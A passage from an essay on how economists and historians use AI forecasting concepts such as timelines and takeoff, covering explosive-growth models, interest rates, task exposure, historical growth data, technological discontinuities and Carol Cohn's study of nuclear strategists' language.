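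*The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), an earlier draft by the same three economists, used forecasts from the prediction website Metaculus to argue that the subject was urgent. In 2020 the site's median date for a general AI system was 2062, and by late 2024 it was 2032. But most of the signs of transformation the draft proposed watching are ordinary economic ones, such as productivity, wages, interest rates and workers' share of national income.

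The draft also identified a problem with calling AI transformative once it can do some share of human tasks, such as 80%. As machines take over tasks, people move on to new ones, and machines have probably taken over more than 80% of what people did in 1800. Anyone who uses such a threshold therefore has to specify which year's tasks count.

In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, held a conference on transformative AI. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that Brynjolfsson asked participants to "suspend disbelief" and start from something like the "country of geniuses in a data center" that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had described. Amodei's phrase refers to millions of AI systems, each at least as good as the world's best minds in nearly every field and 10 to 100 times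 faster.

The assumption led to questions that few economists would otherwise have asked. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb considered what managers would do with a sudden supply of genius, and concluded that much of it would at first go to waste because most firms organise work so that employees rarely have to solve unusual problems. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig asked whether AI could make central planning more efficient than markets, which would contradict Friedrich Hayek's argument that decentralised decisions work better. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet modelled how AI that passes on information perfectly could leave people with too little reason to produce it.

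Economists have borrowed sources as well as questions. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) cites a report on "AI takeoff speeds" and a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), alongside articles from the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. A Stanford Digital Economy Lab course page, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, includes a session on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Its readings include work by Nick Bostrom and the economist William Nordhaus.

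### When machines do the research

In many growth models, new ideas come from researchers, whose number can in the long run grow only as fast as the population. Aghion, Jones and Jones modelled AI taking over research tasks. As Chow and colleagues explain, faster automation of research in this model has the same effect on growth as a faster-growing population, and under some conditions output becomes infinite at a finite date.

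Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, make the condition precise. A simplified version of their model has

Y = AKᵝ

where Y is output, A is productivity and K is capital, including any computers that do people's jobs. The exponent β is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. People reinvest some of the output in capital and some in research, which raises A. But ideas get harder to find, and Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from American data which implies that 1% more research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 0.32%. Increasing both capital and research by 1% therefore raises output by about β + 0.32 per cent. If that sum is greater than 1, each round of investment brings a more than proportional return, and growth keeps accelerating.

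β is now about 0.3, because production also needs workers and investment can't make more of them. That makes the sum about 0.62. If AI could replace workers everywhere, doubling the machines would roughly double output, so β would be close to 1 and the sum about 1.32. Growth would accelerate for any β above 0.68.

This is a gain over I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which left open whether the exponent k was greater than 1, because economists already had data for estimating a similar quantity for the whole economy. However, the figure of 0.32 comes from human researchers, and AI researchers might run out of good ideas faster or more slowly than people do. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they are extending growth models well beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

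They also show that growth could explode without any new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. They use a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs to calculate that the hardware to match one worker would cost about $15,000, assuming software as efficient as the brain. At that price, an economy that saved a fifth of its output, which is not unusual for a Western country, could add such workers fast enough to grow by more than 30% a year.

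Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They considered nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and people's preference for goods and services from other people. They fairly complain that many critics never calculated how much these obstacles would slow growth, but optimists have also had to guess at some important quantities, such as the economic value of superhuman abilities. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) says that newer work by Davidson sets out the "demanding conditions" under which automated AI research would cause explosive growth.

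Economists have also started to model catastrophe. Charles Jones analyses how much existential risk is worth accepting for faster growth. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find that society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually if its harms are uncertain and adoption is irreversible, since waiting gives people time to learn. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on AI safety. Poland's National Science Centre funded their work, so economists can sometimes study p(doom) without money from an AI safety funder.

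### Reading timelines from interest rates

Chow and colleagues propose a way to check AI timelines against the beliefs of people with money at stake. They use a standard equation for the real interest rate, which is the interest rate after subtracting expected inflation:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected yearly growth of consumption, and ρ (rho) is impatience, the rate at which people discount well-being just because it comes later. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when interest rates change. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that wealth now, so they save less and borrow more, which raises the interest rate.

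With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, expected growth of 2% gives r = 1% + 2% = 3%. Expected growth of 30% gives r = 31%, which would be unprecedented. The size of the effect depends heavily on σ, which economists usually put between 0.2 and 2. With expected growth of 30%, r is 16% at σ = 2 and 61% at σ = 0.5.

A yearly risk of extinction also raises r, because people have less reason to save for a year they may not live to see. The risk acts like extra impatience, so it adds to ρ. If growth is 2% and the yearly risk of extinction is also 2%, r is about 1% + 2% + 2% = 5%. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect fast growth or that they fear extinction, and the equation alone isn't enough to tell which. But low rates would suggest that investors expect neither explosive growth nor extinction soon.

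When Chow and colleagues first published the argument, on the Effective Altruism Forum, they noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In March 2026, on a Mercatus Center podcast, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

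Chow and colleagues use surveys of professional forecasters and bond data from many countries, and they have good evidence that real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. But their data include no country where people expected growth of 30%, and the link might fail for AI for several reasons.

One is uncertainty. A fuller version of the equation subtracts v/(2σ²), where v is the variance of consumption growth, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. Suppose news about AI raises investors' expected growth from 2% to 4%, but also raises the standard deviation of the growth they expect from almost nothing to 20 percentage points. Then v = 0.04. With σ = 1, the extra term subtracts 2 percentage points, so r stays at 3% even though investors' view of the future has changed greatly.

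The effect on interest rates also depends on what kind of growth AI brings. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept a version of this point. If growth brings entirely new goods, an extra dollar could be as valuable to people when they are rich as it is now. Someone who expects to be able to buy an extra decade of healthy life in 2045 may want to save for it, even if they expect to be rich. Interest rates might also stay low if people care only about how much they have relative to others.

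Who receives the new income also matters. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) starts from forecasters' timelines and assumes that households with more wealth when transformative AI arrives will control more of the automated labour. In the main scenarios, competition for that wealth pushes one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. In a later model by Maresca, which makes different assumptions about who owns risky assets, good news about AI can instead lower the yields on safe bonds.

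Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied American government bond yields around the time of 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls occurred mostly around releases after which the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier.

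In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or a world without scarcity) by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for faster AI progress to do either. They discuss other explanations, such as wealthy households saving their gains from AI, or AI improving the government's finances and so making its bonds safer, but they can't tell from their data which is right.

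The results suggest that investors take transformative AI seriously, but they make it much harder to infer a date for its arrival from the interest rate. Andrews and Farboodi also needed both vocabularies, using a forecasters' timeline to sort the releases and a theory of bond prices to interpret what followed.

### Tasks and bottlenecks

Forecasts of AI's abilities are of little use for predicting output without estimates of which tasks will change and how much money that will save. Acemoglu made such estimates in 2024, and his became the best-known sceptical forecast. He put the share of tasks exposed to AI at about 20%, weighted by value. He estimated that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of these within ten years, or roughly 4.6% of all tasks, and that AI would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%.

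He used Hulten's theorem to get from tasks to the whole economy. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) explains that the theorem limits the total gain according to the affected tasks' share of GDP. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity increase of about 0.66% over the decade.

This estimate is partly out of date because it relied on what AI could do around the time of GPT-4, but the method makes it easy to put in newer figures. If the share of tasks and the saving on each both doubled, the gain would be four times as large, or about 2.6% over ten years.

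Other economists estimated much larger gains without assuming better AI. Aghion and Bunel also started from ratings of the tasks that GPT-4 could perform, but they made different assumptions about adoption and profitability. Karger and colleagues report that Aghion and Bunel estimated gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's 0.07. People who agree about what a model can do may therefore disagree widely about its effect on the economy, and a forecast of capabilities alone would not show that disagreement.

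Another reply is that productivity gains can take years to appear. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend heavily on retraining people and redesigning their work. Official statistics miss much of this investment, so productivity can look disappointing before it rises. Hulten's theorem also leaves out the possibility that AI will produce new ideas, which drives the explosive growth models. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson had been arguing publicly about these questions for months.

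Economists' most useful warning for forecasters may be about bottlenecks. Suppose that output Y requires two kinds of work, perhaps analysis (A) and physical experiments (B), and that more of one is a poor replacement for the other:

Y = 1/(0.5/A + 0.5/B)

A and B both start at 1, so Y does too. AI then improves the analysis, A, while B stays at 1. The last column of the table shows Y if the two could replace each other perfectly, so that Y = 0.5A + 0.5B.

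| Analysis (A) | Output with a bottleneck | Output with perfect replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 50.5 |

As A grows, output with the bottleneck approaches 2 but never reaches it, because 0.5/B stays at 0.5. A benchmark might show that A has risen a hundredfold, but not whether output is 1.98 or 50.5.

The obvious reply is that B won't stay at 1. Erdil and Besiroglu are discussing AI that can replace people across most or all tasks, which would include running the experiments. The questions then are how soon robots will be good enough, how quickly anyone can build them and whether regulators will approve the results. These are easier to investigate than whether takeoff will be "fast". In a chapter for the NBER volume, Benjamin Jones concludes that the number of different tasks AI can do matters more than extraordinary ability at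 a few.

### What economists and AI experts expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists and AI experts (employees of AI companies and policy researchers who work on AI). The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

| Forecast | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
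| Around 2030, rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Around 2050 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Around 2050, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% |

Economists and AI experts gave the same forecast for 2030 and differed most about the long-run effects of very capable AI. Even there, their typical ranges overlapped a good deal. For 2050 under rapid progress, the economists' range was 1% to 7% and the AI experts' was 2.3% to 9.3%. Economists also disagreed with one another more than the typical economist disagreed with the typical AI expert.

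In an older survey by Korinek and others, which Chow and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist expected it after 2070, though the answers depended on the wording. The newer survey asked different questions, so comparing the two doesn't show how much economists' views have changed. Economists in the newer survey gave, on average, a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They still expected ordinary growth, partly because of slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure.

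The final sample had only 69 economists. Of these, 24 worked on AI, 43 worked on growth and technological change, and two came from a list of especially prominent economists, so the results may not represent the profession. The survey also closed in February 2026, before some large advances in AI. Still, it offers some evidence that economists can use another field's terms without adopting its conclusions. They accepted a scenario that described the future in terms of AI's capabilities, and most still thought that growth would stay within the range of the past century.

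### What a capability scenario leaves out

The same survey built an economic assumption into a definition. Respondents were to treat AI as having an ability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. This made the scenarios clearer, but it settled in advance how the price of AI compared with the price of labour. That comparison matters a great deal to firms, and an economist might have wanted to forecast it separately.

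Some models remove much more. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes an economic analysis of "Plan A", a proposal for an internationally verified slowdown in AI development. The analysis assumes that AI will soon be able to replace human researchers and that work that people want done by other people adds almost nothing to output. These assumptions nearly remove B from the earlier equation. The analysis projects 50% growth in 2032. Windfall Trust objects that its assumptions leave out most economic frictions.

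When economists start from an assumption about AI's capabilities, they can also become less critical of the people who supply it. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an article for the NBER, Korinek argues that economists should study the subject because its consequences could be so large. The article cites predictions by Geoffrey Hinton, but also by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei of Anthropic, who run companies that sell AI. Korinek acknowledges how uncertain the predictions are, but an economist studying the oil industry would still want some evidence about future demand from outside the industry.

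Economists can put prices, adoption, institutions and distribution back into the models, and often do, which is the best reply to these worries. Several chapters in the NBER volume start from extremely capable AI and then concentrate on these subjects. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton show how workers in a country that imports AI could lose their jobs and pay high prices to a foreign monopolist. Pascual Restrepo finds that workers' share of national income could approach zero even if people still have some work. Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argue that GDP leaves out much of what AI provides, such as free digital services. If they are right, economists who define transformative AI as 30% growth in GDP could overlook a transformation.

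So the vocabulary doesn't prevent economists from asking their usual questions. The larger risk is that they skip an earlier one. Someone who assumes a country of geniuses and then asks who will own it hasn't asked why companies are building that technology rather than another. The answer depends partly on taxes, wages and what investors will pay for. Acemoglu's work is valuable here, even to people who think his estimate was far too low, because he made profitability one of the inputs.

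### "Exposure" and "tasks"

AI companies have adopted economists' terms. Economists use task-based models, which treat a job as a bundle of tasks, to study which tasks machines can do. "Exposure" measures how far a technology could affect the tasks in an occupation. Tyna Eloundou, then at OpenAI, and colleagues used both ideas to study large language models. They rated tasks from O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor, and estimated that GPT-4 and software built on it could significantly affect at least half the tasks in 19% of American jobs.

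Anthropic's Economic Index uses tasks from the same database, although outsiders have to rely on the company's data. By using a list of tasks that labour economists already knew, instead of only benchmark scores, both companies made it possible to compare AI's abilities with employment records. Several research teams have now made such comparisons, according to a Brookings review.

The most prominent example is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records of several million American workers from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers had no comparable gap.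 The difference came mainly from reduced hiring, and young people's employment fell most where AI substituted for workers' tasks rather than complementing them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that these facts don't prove AI was the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. But their study examines AI's early effects on work about as directly as any study has, and it relies on exposure, tasks and headcounts rather than timelines or takeoff.

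Economists can also use a company's data without keeping its vocabulary. Anthropic's index labels uses of Claude "automative" if they substitute for a person's work and "augmentative" if they complement it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these labels at first but have since replaced "augmentative" with "complementary usage" in their text. In growth theory, "labour-augmenting" technology is formally defined as technology that multiplies the effective amount of labour in the production function. Such technology can raise or lower the demand for workers, so calling a use of AI "augmentative" could have misled their economist readers.

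## What do historians gain and lose?

AI forecasters use history mainly as data. They extend long series of population and output into the future, and they count how often past technologies improved suddenly. Historians more often try to explain how a particular change happened and why people at the time acted as they did. People have based AI forecasts on both kinds of history and reached very different conclusions.

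### Twelve thousand years of growth

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The first estimate, in 1990 dollars, is $1.6 billion, or four million people times $400 each, roughly what a person needs to survive. The last is about $74 trillion. Over the whole period, the economy tended to grow faster as it became larger. A larger economy can put more people and money into finding new ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a plough.

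Such growth follows the earlier equation for a self-improving machine with k greater than 1, so it becomes infinite at a finite date. Let y be output, starting at 1, and take k = 2:

dy/dt = ay²

where a = 0.02 per year. The growth rate is ay, so it starts at 2% a year, reaches 4% when output has doubled and 20% when output has grown tenfold. Solving the equation gives

y = 1/(1 − 0.02t)

After 50 years the denominator is zero and output is infinite. Steady growth of 2% would have multiplied output by only about 2.7.

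| Years | Accelerating growth | Steady 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 25 | 2 | 1.65 |
| 40 | 5 | 2.23 |
| 49 | 50 | 2.66 |
| 50 | Infinite | 2.72 |

After ten years the two curves differ by only about 2%, so someone with rough early data could not tell which one they were on.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve like this to world population and found that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They were evidently joking about the date. Population growth peaked in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote. Roodman takes an infinite forecast as a sign that the model will fail at some point, though perhaps only after output has become enormous. In one version of the model that includes natural resources, the boom uses them up and output collapses.

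Roodman's main model makes the growth rate proportional to yᴮ, and he estimates B at about 0.55, compared with 1 in the example above. Any B above zero eventually gives infinite output. With B = 0.55, the example would take about 91 years to reach infinite output instead of 50. The model also adds random shocks, so each simulation produces a different history. In one of the first twenty, growth exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it had not by 5000 CE. In simulations starting from 2019, the median date for the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

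Roodman also checked where the model fails. He fitted it to the data up to a given date and simulated what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. It was also unusually high in 1870 and 1913, but has been unusually low since 1990. The model therefore underestimates the Industrial Revolution and overestimates recent growth. Roodman (2026) still gives 2047 as the median in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. He presents it as an "outside view" to set against the more common expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

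In this argument, AI is the reason growth might accelerate again. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas. This feedback loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI can do people's work, including research, more output can again lead to more workers and more ideas. This version of the argument depends less on the shape of the growth curve than on why it changed in the nineteenth century, a subject historians of the family know a lot about.

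### Guesses about the year 1

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) began as a hobby project by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher interested in the long-term future. He found very little evidence that growth had been accelerating along such a curve since the start of farming. Growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that could have been a single transition from one rate to another. The economist Michael Kremer had made the classic case for the curve in 1993. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all went back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

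The historians who produced such figures acknowledged the problem. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates are widely used, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

A modest error in one population estimate can change whether growth appears to have accelerated or slowed. Suppose the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 200 million in the year 1 and 450 million in 1500. Population then grew by about 0.039% a year in the first period and 0.054% in the second, so growth accelerated. If there were 300 million people in the year 1 instead, the rates were 0.043% and 0.027%, so growth slowed.

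Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of this in a reply. But he argued that even without the early figures, the data since 1500 fit continuous acceleration much better than one or two sudden changes of rate. He also pointed out that the belief in separate agricultural and industrial revolutions rests partly on the same guesswork. Garfinkel's best guess was that early growth followed no neat pattern and stayed below some rough ceiling.

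Roodman replied too, in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when any B above zero leads to the same outcome. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, but noted that this need not make the future calmer. In 2000, Robin Hanson modelled history as a series of separate jumps. He concluded that after the next one the economy might double in days or weeks, though that is a very large conclusion to draw from two or three past events.

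Garfinkel seems right about the ancient data, and Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* claimed only a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration. The case for explosive growth therefore rests mostly on the past five centuries and on economic theory. The graph's data points span twelve thousand years, which makes it look much better supported than it is.

### Counting sudden jumps

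A "reference class" is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to suggest what will happen. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, built one to find out how often technology improves abruptly. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years of ordinary progress had occurred at once. They called a jump "large" if it equaled at least 100 years of progress and "robust" if it clearly broke with the trend.

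Ten events passed both tests, including the first Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress, so one jump may be a sign that more will follow. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had a substantial jump.

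Of the trends, 32% had at least one large, robust jump. Grace warns that people had suggested many of the trends because they looked abrupt, so the figure is at best an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, and supposes that a third of those, or 8% of the 50, might meet AI Impacts' standard. A forecaster who wants a starting probability for a sudden jump in AI could therefore defend either 8% or 32%, and would still have to decide whether AI belongs with these technologies. A LessWrong discussion, *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, considers whether AI will be more like big ships and buildings, which people can simply scale up, than like lasers or nuclear weapons.

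The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship the Great Eastern seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But British warships had been growing along something closer to the accelerating curve above, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for another four decades. This is one of the few cases in which people approached a singularity on a graph, and progress stopped for a while.

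### Electric factories and American engineers

The economic historian Paul David asked why electricity took so long to make factories more productive. Edison had a working lamp in 1879 and power stations in New York and London by about 1881, but electric lighting and motors did not reach half of their potential users until the 1920s. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that factories were slow to electrify because it did not pay to replace equipment that still worked.

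In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned the machines through shafts and belts. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor gained fairly little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines to suit the work. That often required a new building and workers with new skills. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, DeLong applies this history to AI and expects AI's effects on productivity to be very uneven and slow to appear in official statistics.

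In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses similar history to explain why some countries become more powerful than others. He argues that spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, throughout the economy matters more than dominating the newest industries, which is a common explanation. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States was better at spreading new machinery across many industries, partly because it trained so many ordinary mechanical engineers. Applied to AI, this suggests that the country with the best model may gain less than a country whose firms and hospitals learn to use a slightly worse model.

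These explanations come from a few cases, and other cases could suggest different ones. The economist Paul Krugman observes that commentators on AI rely heavily on the example of electrification. He would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which no radical new technology drove, and to the computer boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early. Kishtainy, writing for the IMF (2025), points out that computers raised productivity much faster than steam did at first, and concludes that societies have become better at exploiting new technologies. If so, AI may raise productivity sooner than the comparison with electrification suggests.

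### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used this kind of history to make a forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will shape what AI does, as they shaped earlier inventions, and that nobody should think of AI as a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

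*AI as Normal Technology* divides the process by which AI changes the economy into stages. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn them into products, people and firms adopt the products, and whole industries then reorganise around them. Each stage can only move so fast, so a better model does not change the economy by itself. Narayanan's slides of the same title use the electrification of factories as the historical example. The paper also predicts slower adoption for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

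Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff and regard superintelligence, as people usually describe it, as incoherent. They do not give probabilities. They say they have tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, but "normal" covers so much that this will be hard to judge. A technology as important as electricity that spread in fifteen years might count for or against them. (They later discussed such questions with the people behind *AI 2027*.)

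The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* objects that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison for AI. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed brains, and it is unclear where they would go if machines replaced brains as well. This argument is a good reason to doubt that AI's eventual effects will be familiar, but it does not show that they will arrive quickly.

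A more serious problem for the forecast is that AI may speed up its own adoption. An AI system might rewrite a firm's old software, plan a new way of working and teach it to the staff, whereas a dynamo could not redesign a factory or train its workers. AI also reaches customers through computers and networks they already have. As an earlier section described, even enthusiasts badly underestimated the revenue of AI companies in 2025. This suggests that firms were buying AI faster than the analogy with electricity implies.

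This objection is stronger for some industries than for others. If David is right that factories were slow to change because replacing old equipment cost too much, then AI that makes replacement cheap would remove much of the reason for delay. This seems likely in software and advertising. In medicine, much of the delay has other causes. An AI could draft a hospital's new procedures in an afternoon, but someone would still have to try them on patients, wait for the results and decide who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that their view would hold even if AI improved itself. That is plausible for hospitals, but much less so for AI companies, whose managers can change their own procedures whenever they like.

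### What historians could use

Historians can learn from the forecasters' calculations. Roodman's test shows that nineteenth-century growth was well outside the earlier pattern, even though the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small ripples on a smooth climb in his graph. A historian who believes the Industrial Revolution was a real break can therefore say how surprising it was, compared with what, and which new figures would change the answer. Historians constantly argue about whether some change was a turning point, but they seldom state the comparison this clearly.

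Counting can also correct a familiar story. Grace found that American cotton production was already growing just as fast before Eli Whitney's cotton gin, the 1793 machine for removing seeds from cotton that often gets the credit for transforming the industry. Grace also found that two earlier, more obscure gins may have been bigger improvements. The data are poor, but a specialist could check these findings in the archives.

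### What the graphs leave out

AI Impacts measured the cotton gin in pounds of cotton per person per day. Many of those people were enslaved, and the growth of cotton was closely tied to who owned them and who profited. A historian would want to know how planters, merchants and politicians defended slavery while the industry grew, and how enslaved people resisted. The answers wouldn't change the number of pounds, but they would matter a lot to someone asking who will control AI and who will have to work alongside it.

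Other trends reflect what people wanted more than what they could do. In the First World War the German army built the Paris Gun, which fired shells about 25 miles into the air. The previous known record was around one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time, but nobody had thought it worth building until the army wanted to frighten Parisians. Egyptians built the pyramid of Djoser as a king's tomb, but on a graph of building heights it appears as an early entry in the competition that led to the Eiffel Tower.

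Statistical models of history treat chance and individual decisions as noise. Roodman calls the downturns in his simulations "statistical Black Deaths". The simulations do show that history could have gone very differently, which a single smooth curve does not, but random shocks leave out the people whose decisions changed events. Cyrus Field kept raising money for the transatlantic cable after others had lost interest, and Grace thinks he may have brought it forward by years. Forecasters have a practical reason to care about people like Field, because a few determined people could also hasten or delay advanced AI.

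Averages also hide the people who lose out. Kishtainy recalls Friedrich Engels's argument that machines and factories had blighted the lives of English workers, and the economic historian Robert Allen has found data that support the basic pattern Engels described. Rising world output was little comfort to workers who lived through those decades. Historians can use numbers to show this, as Allen does. Forecasters leave out distribution only when they choose a single total to represent all of history.

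### Do historians talk about takeoff?

Few historians seem to have adopted the forecasters' terms. *Hooray! Post-Fordism Is Finally Here!* is by an economic historian who often gets drawn into conversations about "what AI means" and thinks history can help with two main questions: whether AI will complement workers or replace them, and whether a few people will control it or many will have access. Neither question is about when something will happen. DeLong, also an economic historian, writes about "general purpose technology". His own term, MAMLM (modern advanced machine-learning models), borrows from machine learning but not from the rationalists.

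Others focus more on AI as a research tool. Gilman's *AI Is the Historiographical Wave of the Future* argues that language models will make historians better at their work, and compares colleagues' worries with those about digital methods in the 1990s. Gilman's first book was a history of modernization theory, the Cold War attempt to describe how poor countries become modern, whose best-known exponent was Walt Rostow, known for the idea of economic "take-off". A historian could study AI forecasters in the same way, asking why the stages of development they described seemed natural at the time.

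A handful of essays can't show how a whole profession talks, but these are consistent with the wider evidence, which also lacks forecasting terms. Forecasters have used historians' findings much more than they have worked with historians. AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, converted DeLong's estimates of world output into doubling times, and Roodman's first data point uses a subsistence income from the economic historian Angus Maddison. The forecasters chose the question, combined the figures and decided what they meant for AI.

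This partly resembles an enforced trading zone. Each side keeps its own language, and the forecasters alone decide how to combine the two sides' work. But nobody forced the historians to contribute. They had published their estimates for other purposes, and they lose nothing by ignoring how forecasters use them. It is doubtful whether this counts as trade at all, since using someone's published work is not the same as cooperating with them.

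The arrangement still has drawbacks for both historians and forecasters. A historian who knows that a figure for the year 1 is a guess has little chance to say so before forecasters plot it on a graph. The forecasters had to discover the weakness themselves, and the people who debated it on the Effective Altruism Forum were Garfinkel, Christiano and Roodman, none of whom is a professional historian.

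## What do security scholars gain and lose?

In the summer of 1984, 48 college teachers attended a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons, taught by civilian strategists who moved between universities, think tanks and government. One of the teachers, Carol Cohn, then spent a year at a university centre for defence technology and arms control, where she listened to lectures, talked with analysts and interviewed students. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes how she learned to speak as the strategists did.

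When she first tried to discuss strategy in plain English, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, however well informed her questions were. When she began to use terms like "escalation dominance" and "preemptive strikes", they gave her long and detailed answers. Learning the language also led her to better questions, such as which institutions were responsible for the constant renewal of nuclear arsenals. But she found the acronyms fun to say, and the more she used them, the less nuclear war frightened her.

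But some of Cohn's concerns became hard to express. The strategists didn't use the word "peace", and anyone who said it sounded like an activist. The nearest term was "strategic stability", which referred to the balance of weapons. Cohn found she could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn.

One of her examples is a commentator's argument about missiles that carry a single warhead. Suppose each side has 1,000 of them, and destroying an enemy missile in its silo takes two warheads. A side that fires everything destroys 500 missiles and has none left, while its victim still has 500. The commentator concluded that the aggressor "ends up worse off than the aggressed". If each missile carried ten warheads, one missile could destroy five, and striking first would give an advantage. This comparison is useful for designing arms treaties, but it counts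 only missiles and leaves out the thousand nuclear explosions in the country described as better off.

Cohn concluded that learning such a language changes how people think, not just what they can say. Her evidence is mostly her own experience at one centre, so it can't show how often this happens. She also doubted that strategic language had much effect on decisions about weapons, and suspected that officials mostly used it to justify choices they had made for other reasons. If she was right, analysts would listen to an outsider who learned the language, but the outsider might have little influence on policy.

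### From nuclear strategy to AI

Cohn's attempt to speak plain English was a small version of the power test, because defense intellectuals would not listen to her when she refused to use their vocabulary. AI forecasters might treat a newcomer who avoids "timelines" and "takeoff" the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

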